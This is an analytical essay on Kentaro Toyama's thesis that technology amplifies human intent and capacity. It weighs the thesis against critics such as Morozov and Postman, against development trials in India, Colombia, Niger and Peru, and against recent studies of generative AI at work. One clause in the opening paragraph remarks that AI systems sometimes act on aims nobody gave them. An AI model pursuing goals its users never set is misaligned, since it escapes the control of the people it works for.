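# Kentaro Toyama's amplification view of technology, its rival critiques, and the case of AI as an agent

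## Toyama's claim that technology only amplifies human forces

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the amplification thesis to explain why computers and phones so often failed to reduce poverty. According to the thesis, technology multiplies the intent and capacity people already have. Intent is what people and institutions want to do with a technology, for good or ill. Capacity is the skills, education, connections and working institutions they bring to it. Toyama denies that technology can make up for a lack of either, so he rejects techno-optimism, the belief that spreading technology will by itself produce social progress. Other critics of that belief, including Evgeny Morozov and Neil Postman, start from different premises. Artificial intelligence is a harder test of the thesis than phones were, because AI systems do skilled work and sometimes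 act on aims nobody gave them.

Toyama developed the idea after seeing his own projects fail. He took a doctorate in computer science, worked on machine vision at Microsoft, and moved to Bangalore in 2004 to help lead the company's new research centre. Its projects were in information and communication technology for development (ICT4D), which applies computers and phones to global poverty. In an interview with Bergstein, *Putting Technology in Its Place* (2015), Toyama counted fifty-odd projects he had joined or supervised. Very few seemed worth expanding. Pilots that succeeded as research often failed elsewhere, and in some schools computers made things worse. The government called teachers away for other duties, and rural clinics were so poor that a laptop for telemedicine was, in his words, "an incredibly thin cover".

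One project that did work was Digital Green, which shows farmers videos of other farmers demonstrating better practices. A trained mediator runs each screening and prompts discussion. Toyama told Bergstein that many of the farmers see agricultural programmes on their own televisions but do not act on them. He also writes a satirical blog as the Jester. In a post there, *Boston Review: Can Technology End Poverty?*, he wrote that Digital Green was ten times as cost-effective as ordinary farm advice. He added that its spread was limited by the number of organisations already giving good advice, which more camcorders would not increase.

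His 2015 book *Geek Heresy* turned the lesson into a "Law of Amplification". In *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*, an AAUP review of the book, Henry Reichman quotes Toyama's claim that technologies have no fixed effects: "They magnify existing social forces, which themselves can be good, bad, or neutral."

### The thesis and where it came from

Toyama set out the theory in an academic paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), four years before the book. He wrote that the effect of information technology is multiplicative, not additive. On the additive view, a technology brings a fixed benefit or harm wherever people introduce it. Enthusiasts who think the internet spreads democracy and detractors who think it spreads tyranny can both hold this view. Toyama thinks that whether a technology helps or harms depends on its users. He therefore denies that technology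 can substitute for missing capacity or intent.

Toyama credits the idea to three bodies of earlier work. The closest to his own view is the work of Philip Agre, an information scholar who studied the internet's role in politics. Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, wrote that the internet "changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". People use a new medium to pursue goals that their institutions have already taught them, so the heaviest users of online political information are people who already cared about politics. Agre's version is looser than Toyama's in that he counted hundreds of forces, many of them in conflict, and expected that amplifying them unequally could break an existing settlement and produce something qualitatively new.

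For schools, Toyama relied on Mark Warschauer's work. Warschauer, Knobel and Stone (2004), in *Technology and Equity in Schooling*, compared rich and poor Californian high schools that had similar numbers of computers per student, and found that the computers were used in different social settings. A UC ACCORD policy brief, *Research to Make a Difference*, reports, for example, that teachers in low-performing schools set little computer homework because they did not want to penalise students with no computer at home, and spent class time on basic applications. Teachers in wealthy schools assumed students had a computer at home and set research projects.

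In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, the oldest of the three sources, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when newspapers and broadcasters carry more information on a topic, better-educated people absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. One of their examples came from American polls on whether man would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, belief rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent among the college-educated, but reached only 38 per cent among people with a grade-school education. Both groups learned, which fits the hypothesis because it concerns relative growth. The researchers confined it mainly to public affairs and science news.

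### What a multiplier does to a gap

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two views differ. Suppose two schools have capacities of 10 and 2, and pupils learn in proportion to capacity. If computers add a fixed 5, the schools rise to 15 and 7, and the gap between them stays at 8. If computers multiply capacity by 1.5, the schools rise to 15 and 3. The gap widens to 12, but the stronger school still does five times as well as the weaker one.

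Applying the same multiplier to both schools therefore widens the absolute gap between them but leaves the ratio unchanged. Toyama makes a stronger claim, that technology helps the rich get "proportionately richer". For the ratio to grow, the stronger school must also get a larger multiplier. If the strong school's capacity of 10 is multiplied by 1.5 and the weak school's capacity of 2 by 1.1, the results are 15 and 2.2, and the ratio rises from 5 to nearly 7. Intent determines whether the result is good or harmful. A corrupt office with a capacity of 10 does 10 units of harm, and a multiplier of 1.5 raises that to 15. If capacity is zero, the result is zero whatever the multiplier, which matches Toyama's claim that technology cannot substitute for missing human capacity.

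Toyama names three mechanisms that could make the multipliers unequal. The first is differential access. Technology costs money to buy, run, repair and replace, and companies design for customers who can pay. Hardware suits air-conditioned offices with steady power, and almost all the software used in Africa is in European languages, though the continent has more than 2,000 languages.

Differential capacity remains even when everyone has the same machine. Toyama imagines an academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village who each have 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for a charity, using only an internet-connected computer. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, social ties, self-confidence and organising skill. Since the computers are identical, the difference must lie in the people. But the example doesn't show that the computer multiplied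 their abilities rather than added to them, because it leaves out how much each could have raised in a day without one.

The last mechanism is differential motivation. When a village gets a computer, the main users are young men who play games, watch films and look at pornography, and they often pass over language lessons or accounting tutorials that could raise their incomes. Toyama doesn't moralise about this, since office workers also relax with their phones and the villagers may have done 14 hours of manual labour. He also traces motivation to circumstance, since someone whose harvests depended more on pests and weather than on effort has learned that effort brings little reward.

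These claims imply a stricter test than people usually apply. If technology amplifies existing capacity, gains should rise with that capacity, whereas on the additive view they are the same everywhere. In the example above, the additive gains are 5 and 5 and the multiplied gains are 5 and 1. A trial in which computers have no average effect does not confirm amplification, because the additive view also allows for a machine whose fixed benefit is zero. A researcher would need to measure capacity first, assign the technology at random, and then see who gained. A better test would also randomise capacity, by training the teachers in half of the schools, and check whether computers and training together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

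At a panel in December 2010, Toyama said that computers help students in schools that are already good and tend to hurt schools that function badly, MIT News reported. Multiplication alone doesn't explain the harm, since a multiplier of 1.5 would still raise a weak school from 2 to 3. Something else must cause it, such as computers taking time or money away from teaching.

### Villages, classrooms and a literacy course

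Toyama's longest case is the telecentre, a room of internet-connected computers that a government, charity or company opens in a poor village to speed its development. Toyama recounts that enthusiasts in India called for one in each of the country's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that they could double village incomes. Some centres did help, including one in south India that reported that a video call with a university expert had rescued a farmer's okra crop and saved him over a hundred dollars. But a typical rural centre cost more than $100 a month to run, most could not earn that, and many closed within months or years. In Indian villages, centres were often in the upper-caste quarter, which kept lower-caste villagers away. The few that lasted had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and Toyama calls such a backer the single best predictor of success. The pattern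 fits his thesis, though he concedes that telecentre research is limited in rigour and scale. The evidence is also weaker if researchers identified these backers after the centres had survived rather than beforehand.

The economist Leigh Linden ran randomised trials, which are harder to argue with. He tested a computer-assisted learning programme in western India, in schools that an organisation called Gyan Shala runs for low-income families. J-PAL's *Complement or Substitute?*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such trials, describes two versions. In 23 schools, 392 second and third graders spent an hour a day on the programme in place of normal lessons. In another 37 schools, 682 children had the same hour after school, on top of their lessons. A year later the first group scored 0.57 standard deviations below comparison pupils in mathematics and the second group 0.28 above.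 (A standard deviation measures the usual spread of scores, and half of one is a large effect in education.)

Toyama cites this trial as evidence that computers help when they supplement teachers and hurt when they replace them. It supports his thesis less than he suggests, because he claims that technology can't substitute for missing capacity, and these schools already had working lessons, which the computer hour displaced. Linden showed that the software taught worse than Gyan Shala's teachers, but not how it would do in a school where the teacher never turns up, which matters more for Toyama's thesis.

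The results for individual children are harder still to reconcile with Toyama's statement that the value of educational technology is proportional to "the learning capacity of the pupil" and the skill of the teacher. According to Linden's abstract for *Complement or Substitute?* (2008), most pupils in the after-school version made small, statistically insignificant gains, while the weakest and the older pupils gained between 0.4 and 0.69 standard deviations. J-PAL attributes the weakest pupils' larger gains to the programme's design, which reinforced material the children had already met in class and did not push them on to new topics.

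Linden's other trial, with Felipe Barrera-Osorio, covered 97 schools in Colombia. J-PAL's *The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education* reports no effect on Spanish or mathematics scores after two years, although schools in the programme had an average of 13.4 computers, against 5.1 in the others. The programme included training for teachers, with Spanish as its main target, but only 3 to 4 per cent of pupils in either group used computers in language class, and teachers used the machines to teach computer skills. Toyama plausibly attributes the result to a lack of teachers who could work computers into their lessons. But an average effect of zero cannot distinguish his view from the additive one. The researchers found no differences in effect by age or sex, but comparing effects by the quality of teaching would have been more informative.

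Toyama and the economist Jenny Aker disagreed directly over the literacy programme in Niger. The programme involved 5,600 adult learners in 113 villages, with the charity Catholic Relief Services as partner (J-PAL, *Can mobile phones improve learning?*). Some villages had a standard adult education course, and others had the course plus lessons in using a simple mobile phone. Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert (2012), in *Can Mobile Phones Improve Learning?*, found test scores 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations higher in the phone villages, with an advantage in mathematics that persisted seven months after classes ended. Aker and Ksoll (2020), in *Can ABC lead to sustained 123?*, still found better reading scores there two years after the programme.

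Toyama replied that the phones had magnified the effect of the charity's intensive eight-month course, and that it would be a mistake to conclude that phones spread literacy. The trial's design partly supports him, since everyone the researchers compared had a class to attend. For the same reason, the trial cannot show that phones without a course do nothing, which would require testing villages that had phones but no teacher.

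### Fung, Aker and Karlan

The exchange over Niger was part of a 2010 forum in the magazine *Boston Review* on an essay by Toyama. Morozov and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, also took part. Aker objected mainly to the thought experiment about the researcher and the farmer, and offered another. In hers, a well-off reader and a rural farmer both gain access to a mobile money service, through which the reader's family sends $500 a month and the farmer's family sends $10. The $500 is 25 per cent of the reader's income and the $10 is 80 per cent of the farmer's, so the farmer's life changes more even though the reader gets more money.

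By her figures, if neither person could have received the money without the service, their monthly incomes were $1,500 and $2.50 before it and $2,000 and $12.50 after it. The gap in dollars grew, but the ratio fell from 600 to 160. Technology can therefore increase inequality by one measure while reducing it by the other, and Toyama's corollary that the rich get proportionately richer fails in a case like this.

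Aker added that women in Niger, who have much less education than men, learned faster with the phones than men did. Her explanation was that men travel more and can practise reading and arithmetic outside the village, while a phone gave women a chance to practise that they otherwise lacked. The first working paper on the programme, *ABC, 123*, also reports stronger results for women. The finding comes close to showing technology substituting for human capacity, because Toyama counts connections to other people as part of capacity, and the phone supplied some. His reply in Boston Review discusses the charity's course but not the finding about women.

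Toyama conceded less about phones in general. He answered that billions of subscriptions prove demand but not social value, that the economic benefits researchers had found were limited, and that nobody had weighed those benefits against the harms. He also pointed out that the American poverty rate had stayed near 13 per cent through four decades of invention in computing. Aker had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that, although poverty in Niger rose while phones spread, we cannot infer the effect of phones without knowing how poverty would have changed without them.

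In Boston Review, the political scientist Archon Fung accepted that technology amplifies motives and capabilities, but questioned whether anyone can identify these apart from a particular technology. He argued that the skill a device demands depends on its design, since his three-year-old could find and play a favourite game on an iPhone. He added that people discover what they want from a tool by using it. Since companies already design for the rich, he suggested that engineers could deliberately design for the poor, which he called "affirmative-action engineering". One of his examples was Ushahidi, a platform that Kenyans used to report and map election violence.

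Toyama doubted that such a bias would last, because powerful technologies serve many purposes and the rich, skilled and well connected will make better use of them. A website for complaints about public services achieves nothing if the government has neither the will nor the budget to act. In *Ideas Matter*, on his blog, the Jester (2010) went further and denied that any technology is progressive in itself. He compared development to baseball, where a better bat will not turn a malnourished beginner into a hitter and, among healthy players, helps the good ones more. But he granted that giving the best bats to the worst players "will help", and he called vaccines a partial counterexample, since they are hard to use for ill. He argued that vaccines still magnify human forces, but mostly for good, and that people still have to deliver them. That reply keeps the human role but concedes much of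 Fung's point. If designers can make a technology magnify good uses more than bad ones, it is hard to see why they could not also make it favor weak users over strong ones, and Linden's software did something similar.

The economist Dean Karlan, who otherwise agreed with Toyama, raised another exception. He wrote in Boston Review that some technologies, such as services that spread market prices, work without a motivated organisation behind them. Toyama's paper of the following year suggests an answer, which is that phones amplify an intent and a capacity to talk that nearly everyone already has. This is reasonable, but it means that amplification need not favour the strong where the relevant ability is widely shared.

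### Whether any result could refute it

Toyama told Bergstein that his lab had repeatedly run trials in which the group with technology did better, but that it was wrong to credit the technology, because the partners and the people on the ground had made the success possible. He gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy the same account of his projects: they succeeded where the organisation was good and committed, and no technology could save them where it was dysfunctional. The worry about this method is that if the only sign of a good organisation is that its project succeeded, nothing can count against the thesis, because any success can be attributed to hidden capacity and any failure to a lack of it.

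Part of the problem is confusion about causes. When both groups in a trial work with the same partners, the technology causes the difference between them, given those partners. If technology multiplies a capacity of 10 by 1.5, raising it to 15, it makes no sense to ask whether the 10 or the 1.5 was really responsible. Toyama's point that the gain may disappear with a worse partner is a useful warning to anyone who plans to copy a pilot, but the technology still caused the gain where the trial took place.

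Pedro Ferreira, a reader of Toyama's blog, raised a different difficulty in a comment under the Jester's post. He wrote that every system is a conflict of intents and asked how anyone knows which one the technology is magnifying. His question applies to another trial in Niger, reported in *Call Me Educated* (Aker and Ksoll, 2018), in which some villages with an adult education programme also got phone calls that checked on teachers' attendance. Learners there scored 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher than learners who had the programme alone. If the relevant intent belongs to the teachers, the calls seem to have remedied weak motivation, which Toyama says technology cannot do. If it belongs to the people who arranged the calls, the phones amplified their wish to hold teachers to account. Both descriptions fit the result, so to make a prediction Toyama would have to say beforehand whose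 intent counts.

Toyama's claim about good and bad schools passes this test, because an inspector can rate a school before the computers arrive. His claim about pupils also passes, but the Indian trial goes against it. His website now has a more careful version of the thesis, that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part". This version is easier to defend, but it needs some explanation of where the exceptions occur. The results from Ahmedabad and Niger suggest that one place to look is among weaker learners who have a tool suited to what they lack.

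Fung observed that intention matters in the people who create a technology as well as in those who use it, and the same is true of skill. Somebody who knew how children learn arithmetic designed the exercises in Linden's trial. Toyama would do well not to count that designer's knowledge as the human capacity that the software amplifies, because every tool would then amplify somebody's capacity, and substitution would be impossible by definition. The denial that technology can substitute for human capacity is a claim about the world only if "capacity" means what the users and the institutions around them could do before the tool arrived.

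## Morozov, Postman and the development critics

Toyama argues that a project fails when the people using a technology lack the skill or the will to use it well. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, also objects to some projects that succeed. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he criticizes solutionism, the habit of recasting complex social matters as neat problems with computable solutions. He borrowed the word from writers on architecture and town planning, who use it for schemes that presume a problem without investigating it.

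### A recycling bin that works

One of the book's examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin that researchers in Britain and Germany fitted with a smartphone. The phone photographs the rubbish each time the lid closes. Online workers judge how well the household recycles. The pictures go up on Facebook, and households compete for virtual gold bars and leaves.

Suppose BinCam works perfectly. The household wants to recycle, knows how to, and recycles more once the bin is in the kitchen. BinCam then passes Toyama's test, because it helps capable people with a good aim get more done. Morozov could still reject it because it treats waste as a fault in the household's behaviour and leaves out the question of how much packaging manufacturers should produce. It also offers points to people who might have acted as citizens, and someone who recycles for points has less reason to continue without them. Morozov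 had applied a similar standard to online activism. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* quotes his view that we should also judge it by its "ecological effect on the broader political culture that produces it".

Toyama's closest idea to Morozov's is the "packaged intervention". Aidnography's *Geek Heresy (book review)* (2015) quotes him defining it as any technology, idea or policy that is an "easily replicable partial solution meant to address a social problem". For Toyama, the package is partial because it leaves out the people who have to make it work. He usually accepts the goal, such as literacy or health, and disputes the means, whereas Morozov disputes the definition of the problem.

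His question matters less where the problem is plain. Illiteracy is clearly a problem for an adult in Niger who can't read a text message, though one might ask why the state never gave her a school. Joshua Cohen, a friend who published Morozov's early essays, agreed in *On Evgeny Morozov* (2014) that the tools people have for fixing things help define what needs fixing, often by diminishing it. But he also thought Morozov's criticism was easier than the constructive work he should be doing. Morozov regards his refusal to be useful as an intellectual duty, according to *Evgeny vs. the internet*, a 2014 profile in Columbia Journalism Review.

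The book's other target is internet-centrism, the belief that "the Internet" is a single thing with its own nature, that it explains events, and that regulators should leave it alone. Morozov distrusts the term "the Internet" so much that he keeps it in scare quotes throughout, according to *The Imperfectionist* in The New Atlantis. He called himself a cyber-agnostic and refused to say whether the internet is a tool of liberation or repression. Toyama takes a similar view, denying that it pushes in one direction everywhere.

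Morozov responded to Toyama in a 2010 Boston Review forum, where most of the eight respondents defended ICT4D to some degree, as Inside Higher Ed reported. Morozov called for realistic, context-sensitive and holistic approaches. In his reply, Toyama agreed but found the suggestion abstract and gave more direct advice. He told development workers to find institutions that already get good results and design technology to magnify their efforts, or else to build the human capacity themselves. When dividing money between technology and people, they should invest first in whichever is most lacking, which in the poorest countries is people. He wanted aid agencies to stop promoting technology but didn't want to restrict the market for it.

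Toyama's advice to spend money on human capacity rather than technology doesn't follow from amplification alone. If results are capacity multiplied by technology, a 10 per cent rise in either raises the result by 10 per cent, however scarce each is. He also needs the premise that a given sum buys a larger proportional rise in capacity than in technology. He comes close to supplying this premise when he observes that mobile phones are already everywhere, so spending more on them would add little.

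### Morozov on artificial general intelligence

In May 2023 more than 350 technology executives, researchers and academics signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Morozov replied a month later in the New York Times with *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argued that the real risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, are political. He called its promoters' outlook "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that the technology is inevitable and, once made safe, the best available remedy for humanity's problems.

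Morozov saw the same solutionist bias in a proposal for a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety", because it rested on the assumption that there was no alternative to building such systems. He suggested instead a Manhattan Project for culture, education and the institutions that nurture them. Toyama could support that spending, since he too would fund schools before machines. His reason would be that good schools make technology more useful, whereas Morozov asks who decided that society needed the machines.

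Morozov also compared the promise of general intelligence to Theranos, the company that sold a blood test that never worked. He predicted that AI companies would first attract users with subsidised services and then make dependent users and public agencies pay. The comparison has not held up well as a judgement of what AI can do. By the end of 2024, Morozov was using a language-learning app that ChatGPT had coded for him in less than an afternoon. It produced sixty personalised stories, with audio in six languages, in fifteen minutes. His prediction about prices doesn't depend on the comparison, because a company can raise prices on a product that works.

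He described the app in *The AI We Deserve* (2024), a Boston Review essay to which Brian Eno and others responded. Its main argument is that the founders of AI, working with military and corporate money during the Cold War, reduced intelligence to reaching fixed goals. Morozov contrasts this with a story by Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist, about a Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones. The man has no plan until he notices a stone that might do for a spearhead, and then he decides to make a spear. If the spear goes wrong, he can use the stone for something else.

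Storm's story of the stroller is a difficulty for Toyama. His thesis requires people to have an intent that the tool then multiplies, but in the story the tool helps produce the intent. Archon Fung had made a milder version of the point in the 2010 forum, saying that people discover what they want from a tool by using it. Toyama can reply that the man already wanted food and safety and that the stone served those wants. That is a fair reply about spears, but the more general the want, the less it helps predict what people will do with a new tool.

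Morozov took this further in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter and, in August 2026, in Spanish. He criticised socialists who regard technology as neutral equipment that a better government could redirect. He argued that the values people would use to govern AI are forming as they use it. Nobody voted to make chatting with bots part of daily life, and people are working out what authorship and teaching mean as they use the bots. He wanted cities, cooperatives and artists to build their own AI systems and find out which ways of living with them were worth keeping.

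The economist Aaron Benanav, whose plan for a socialist economy was the essay's main target, answered in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. He pointed out that having a child or moving to another country also changes what a person values, and people still have to choose. A city's AI system would compete for money and energy with other needs, such as cutting carbon emissions, and Morozov didn't say who should decide between them. In his reply, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov complained that Benanav's plan had no account of how people discover new values in the course of production. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the question of who decides. Toyama had tried to fill much the same gap with practical advice in 2010.

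### Postman and the people a technology changes

Neil Postman, an American media theorist, gave the idea of ecological change its best-known form. In a 1998 talk, *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, he said that technological change is ecological, not additive. He compared it to a drop of red dye that colours all the water in a beaker, and said that the printing press likewise changed the whole of Europe.

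Postman also held that every technology carries a bias, an idea about the world that its users absorb without noticing. To a person with a computer, he said, everything looks like data. His book *Technopoly* (1992) gives the mechanical clock as an example. Benedictine monks wanted it to keep their hours of prayer, but within a couple of centuries merchants and employers were using it to regulate work. Toyama could say that the clock amplified the merchants' existing wish for profit. Postman would answer that people could hardly have aimed for fixed working hours and steady production before there were clocks.

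The disagreement between Toyama and Postman is clearest in a classroom. Toyama asks whether the school was good before it got computers. Postman thought that schools had spent four centuries balancing speech, which draws pupils together, against print, which each pupil reads alone. He feared that computers would upset this balance in favour of private problem-solving. A school with excellent teachers and keen pupils would also be at risk, because he feared a change in what teachers and pupils think learning is.

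*Technopoly* also warns that people shift responsibility for outcomes onto more abstract things, such as computers. Postman called this "agentic shift", a term he borrowed from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. When a clerk says that the computer has refused a loan, the customer has nobody to argue with. The computers Postman described had no aims of their own, so responsibility still lay with the people who programmed and used them, as Toyama agrees. Postman worried that people would stop acting as though they were responsible.

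Toyama's 2011 paper contains a possible reply, that detractors who insist on technology's negative impact accept the same additive theory as the enthusiasts, with the sign reversed. This charge is confusing when applied to Postman, who rejected the additive view by name, because the two men use the word differently. Toyama calls an effect additive if it is the same in every setting, while Postman calls a change additive if it leaves the rest of society as it was. Postman could therefore reject additive change in his sense and still believe that television or the computer pushes every society the same way, and he sometimes wrote as though he did. Mark Warschauer's finding that rich and poor Californian schools used similar computers very differently counts against that belief.

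It doesn't count against the idea that technology changes the people who use it, and Toyama now seems to hold a version of that idea. In March 2026 he told Noor Hindi in *Are we doomed by AI?* that it isn't good to have ChatGPT write first drafts that people ought to write themselves. "We lose something in not doing it ourselves," he said. He bans laptops and phones in some of his courses and sets quizzes on paper.

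The amplification thesis could be right about the short run while Postman is right about the long run. In an invented example, a writer with a capacity of 10 uses a tool that multiplies it by 1.5, so she produces 15. If years of leaving first drafts to the tool reduce her capacity to 6, she produces 9 with it, less than the 10 she once managed without it. At each moment the tool still multiplies what she brings, as Toyama says, but he can no longer use capacity measured before the technology arrives to predict what will happen ten years later.

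Toyama was speaking as a teacher and gave no measurements. He also hasn't fully adopted Postman's view, since he told Hindi that whether AI makes humanity better or worse depends on people's moral choices. Postman would have asked whether using AI changes the people who make those choices. *Technopoly* opens with Plato's story of King Thamus, who objected that writing would make people stop exercising their memories. Literate societies still kept a good deal of learning, so a critic who shows that people lose a skill also has to ask what they do with the time and effort they save.

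### Heeks, Ames and the case for better design

Most critics within ICT4D are more practical than Postman. Dorothea Kleine and Tim Unwin complained in a review of the field that it hadn't learned enough from earlier projects. Richard Heeks, a development researcher at the University of Manchester, estimated in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that 35 per cent of government computing projects in developing countries failed totally, 50 per cent failed partly and 15 per cent succeeded. He attributed the failures to the gap between a project's design and the reality of the place where it had to work.

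Heeks compares design with reality on seven dimensions: information, technology, work processes, objectives and values, staff and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. An assessor scores each gap from 0 to 10, and a high total predicts failure. A hospital system designed for steady power, trained clerks and managers who want accurate records would get a high total in a hospital with none of these. The project team can then narrow the gaps by changing either the design or the hospital.

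Toyama objects that this sort of criticism blames failed projects on neglect of local partners, social norms, infrastructure, participation, financing or incentives, "and so on, ad infinitum". He thinks the list lacks a general reason why projects fail in some places and succeed in others, and he offers amplification as the reason. But Heeks's dimensions already include skills, management and objectives, which cover most of what Toyama means by capacity and intent. The two differ over what a good designer can do when capacity or intent is weak. Heeks would simplify the system until the existing staff can run it, while Toyama expects little from a simpler system if the staff don't come to work. The software in Linden's Indian trial supports Heeks, since it suited the weakest pupils, though the teachers in those schools did come to work.

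Morgan Ames, who did fieldwork on One Laptop per Child in Paraguay, found that its designers had misjudged the children who would use it. Nicholas Negroponte launched the project in 2005 to give poor children cheap, rugged laptops that they could explore and program by themselves. In Jenkins (2019), *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, Ames said that most of the children she got to know in Paraguay, and others she met in Uruguay and Peru, weren't very interested in the underpowered machines. When she told friends on the project that a passion for computers is unusual even where children have had good ones for years, they often replied that this machine would have a more universal appeal.

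Ames's book, *The Charisma Machine* (2019), argues that the developers designed for the children they remembered being, mostly boys who had taught themselves to program. Toyama would attribute the children's indifference to differential motivation. Ames adds an explanation of why clever people did not foresee it. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov traces the laptop back to the playful, open-ended computing that Negroponte and Seymour Papert had admired at MIT, and says that without a politics such playfulness easily turns into solutionism.

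### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Negroponte had a serious argument for giving children laptops. Where adults can barely read and good teachers are scarce, children may grow up before better schools arrive. He told the Carnegie Council (2005) that his was "an education project; not a laptop project", since the solution to any big problem includes education. In 2010 he went further and said that you can give children laptops and walk away. GOOD's *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away* (2010) reports his claim that half the Peruvian children who used the laptops were teaching their parents to read and write.

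Negroponte was impatient with people who wanted proof. At the MIT debate in December 2010 he called other panellists' remarks "wrong", "ridiculous" and "nonsense", MIT News reported. Toyama, writing as the Jester, said that Negroponte compared laptops to vaccines and suggested that nothing worth doing needed experimental evaluation. The comparison weakens his case, because vaccines go through large randomised trials before distribution.

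Peru did run a trial, in which a lottery decided which rural primary schools received the laptops. Julián Cristia, Pablo Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared schools with and without the laptops, 319 in all, after about 15 months. In the laptop schools, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers far more in class and at home. Their scores in mathematics and language did not improve. Each laptop came with some 200 books, and the children's homes often had almost none, yet the children read no more than before. They did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skill, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern. An earlier evaluation of the Peruvian programme also found no gains in literacy and reported that pupils' attitudes to school and homework got worse, according to *New Negropontism*, an article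 on the OLPC News site.

The modest cognitive gains left room for hope that the benefits would show up later. A follow-up, *Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto, Diether Beuermann and colleagues, used ten years of records from 531 rural schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on the share of pupils who finished primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. The children became better at using computers but no longer had a cognitive advantage. Teachers had received some training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in lessons.

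This is strong evidence against walking away. It is weaker evidence for amplification, for the same reason as Linden's Colombian trial. The teachers' behavior is better evidence for it, since Toyama had said that laptops would achieve little unless teachers could work them into their lessons. Even so, the researchers concluded, as Heeks might have, that teachers needed more support in using the laptops. Toyama, by contrast, wrote in his Boston Review reply that asking whether to use a technology should come before asking how to design it. On his blog he complained that One Laptop per Child had expected governments to spend $100 million on a minimum order of a million machines.

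Some critics in the field don't put design first. Warschauer and Ames (2010), in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, advised the poorest countries to spend on school buildings, teachers and books, and thought laptops made more sense for richer countries that were already improving their schools. This is very close to Toyama's position. The Peru trial can't show whether it is right, because no group of schools received the laptop money to spend on something else.

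## Whether AI amplifies ability or supplies it

In 2023 Toyama made two statements about AI that are hard to reconcile. The first came in January, when The Conversation asked five researchers what ChatGPT and similar systems would mean for artists and office workers. Toyama expected computers to match and then exceed human intelligence. He thought some people would find a niche, as makers of handmade goods have, but that machines would do most of the work in many fields. He also thought it almost certain that more jobs would disappear and that "those who own creative technology will become the new mega-rich".

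Toyama wrote one part of *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a September debate by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues on the site Divided We Fall. He said that AI is "no exception" to the law of amplification. In his examples, ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and face recognition helps responsible police departments catch suspects but leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. He saw the problem as whether employers would choose to replace people, so he looked to law, culture and social norms for the remedy and sided with the Hollywood writers then on strike. He also called AI "an entity that can rival our intellect".

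Cheating with ChatGPT only partly fits the amplification view. ChatGPT does amplify the student's own wish to cheat. But if the student can't write a decent essay and hands in one that ChatGPT wrote, ChatGPT has supplied a skill the student lacks.

### Replacing a worker and equipping a beginner

Substitution can mean that a machine replaces a skilled worker. Toyama predicts plenty of this. He asks why a company should pay an illustrator a salary for work it can get done for $20 a month, and he has no patience with the idea that AI will only augment people. If one person with AI can do the work of ten, he argues, the company can do without the other nine. (That assumes the company wants no more work done than before.)

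It can also mean that a machine gives an unskilled user an ability they lack, which the amplification thesis denies. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee, another of the five researchers in The Conversation, thought this was already happening. She wrote that novices could produce illustrations, marketing pitches and computer code in minutes, at a quality people usually expect from experts.

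Toyama's prediction makes his denial harder to defend. If a company no longer needs an illustrator, then somebody there who can't draw is getting usable pictures from the software, and could do the same at home. He can hold both views only if using the software well takes skill, such as knowing what to ask for and telling a good result from a bad one. How much skill it takes is an empirical question.

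As with computers in schools, the test is whether gains rise or fall with prior ability. AI is amplifying ability if they rise, and levelling it if they fall, by supplying part of what weaker users lack. Toyama's claim that the strong get proportionately further ahead requires their percentage gains to be larger.

### Support agents and small businesses

The clearest evidence of levelling comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as an AI assistant was phased in. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled became both faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper put the increase in issues resolved an hour at 34 per cent for novice and low-skilled workers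 and found little effect on the most skilled. At those rates, a novice who had resolved two issues an hour would now resolve about 2.7, while an expert who had resolved three would still resolve about three.

The researchers suggest that the assistant spread the practices of the more able agents to everyone else. Toyama could reply that the company already had this skill and the assistant magnified it. That reasonably describes the company, but not the novices, who lacked the skill and performed much better once the assistant supplied some of it. *Generative AI at Work* also reports signs of learning and better English, particularly among international agents, so the assistant may have been building agents' capacity as well as substituting for it.

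AI can also narrow the gap between workers by holding back the best. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI improved the way customer service agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. It also disrupted the work of the top performers.

An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave a random group access to a GPT-4 business assistant. The version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* published in *Management Science* reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But the assistant lowered the performance of owners who had been doing badly at the start by nearly 10 per cent, and may have raised that of owners who had been doing well by over 15 per cent. If a weak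 business would have earned 100 without the assistant and a strong one 200, they would earn about 90 and 230 with it, and the ratio between them would rise from 2 to about 2.6.

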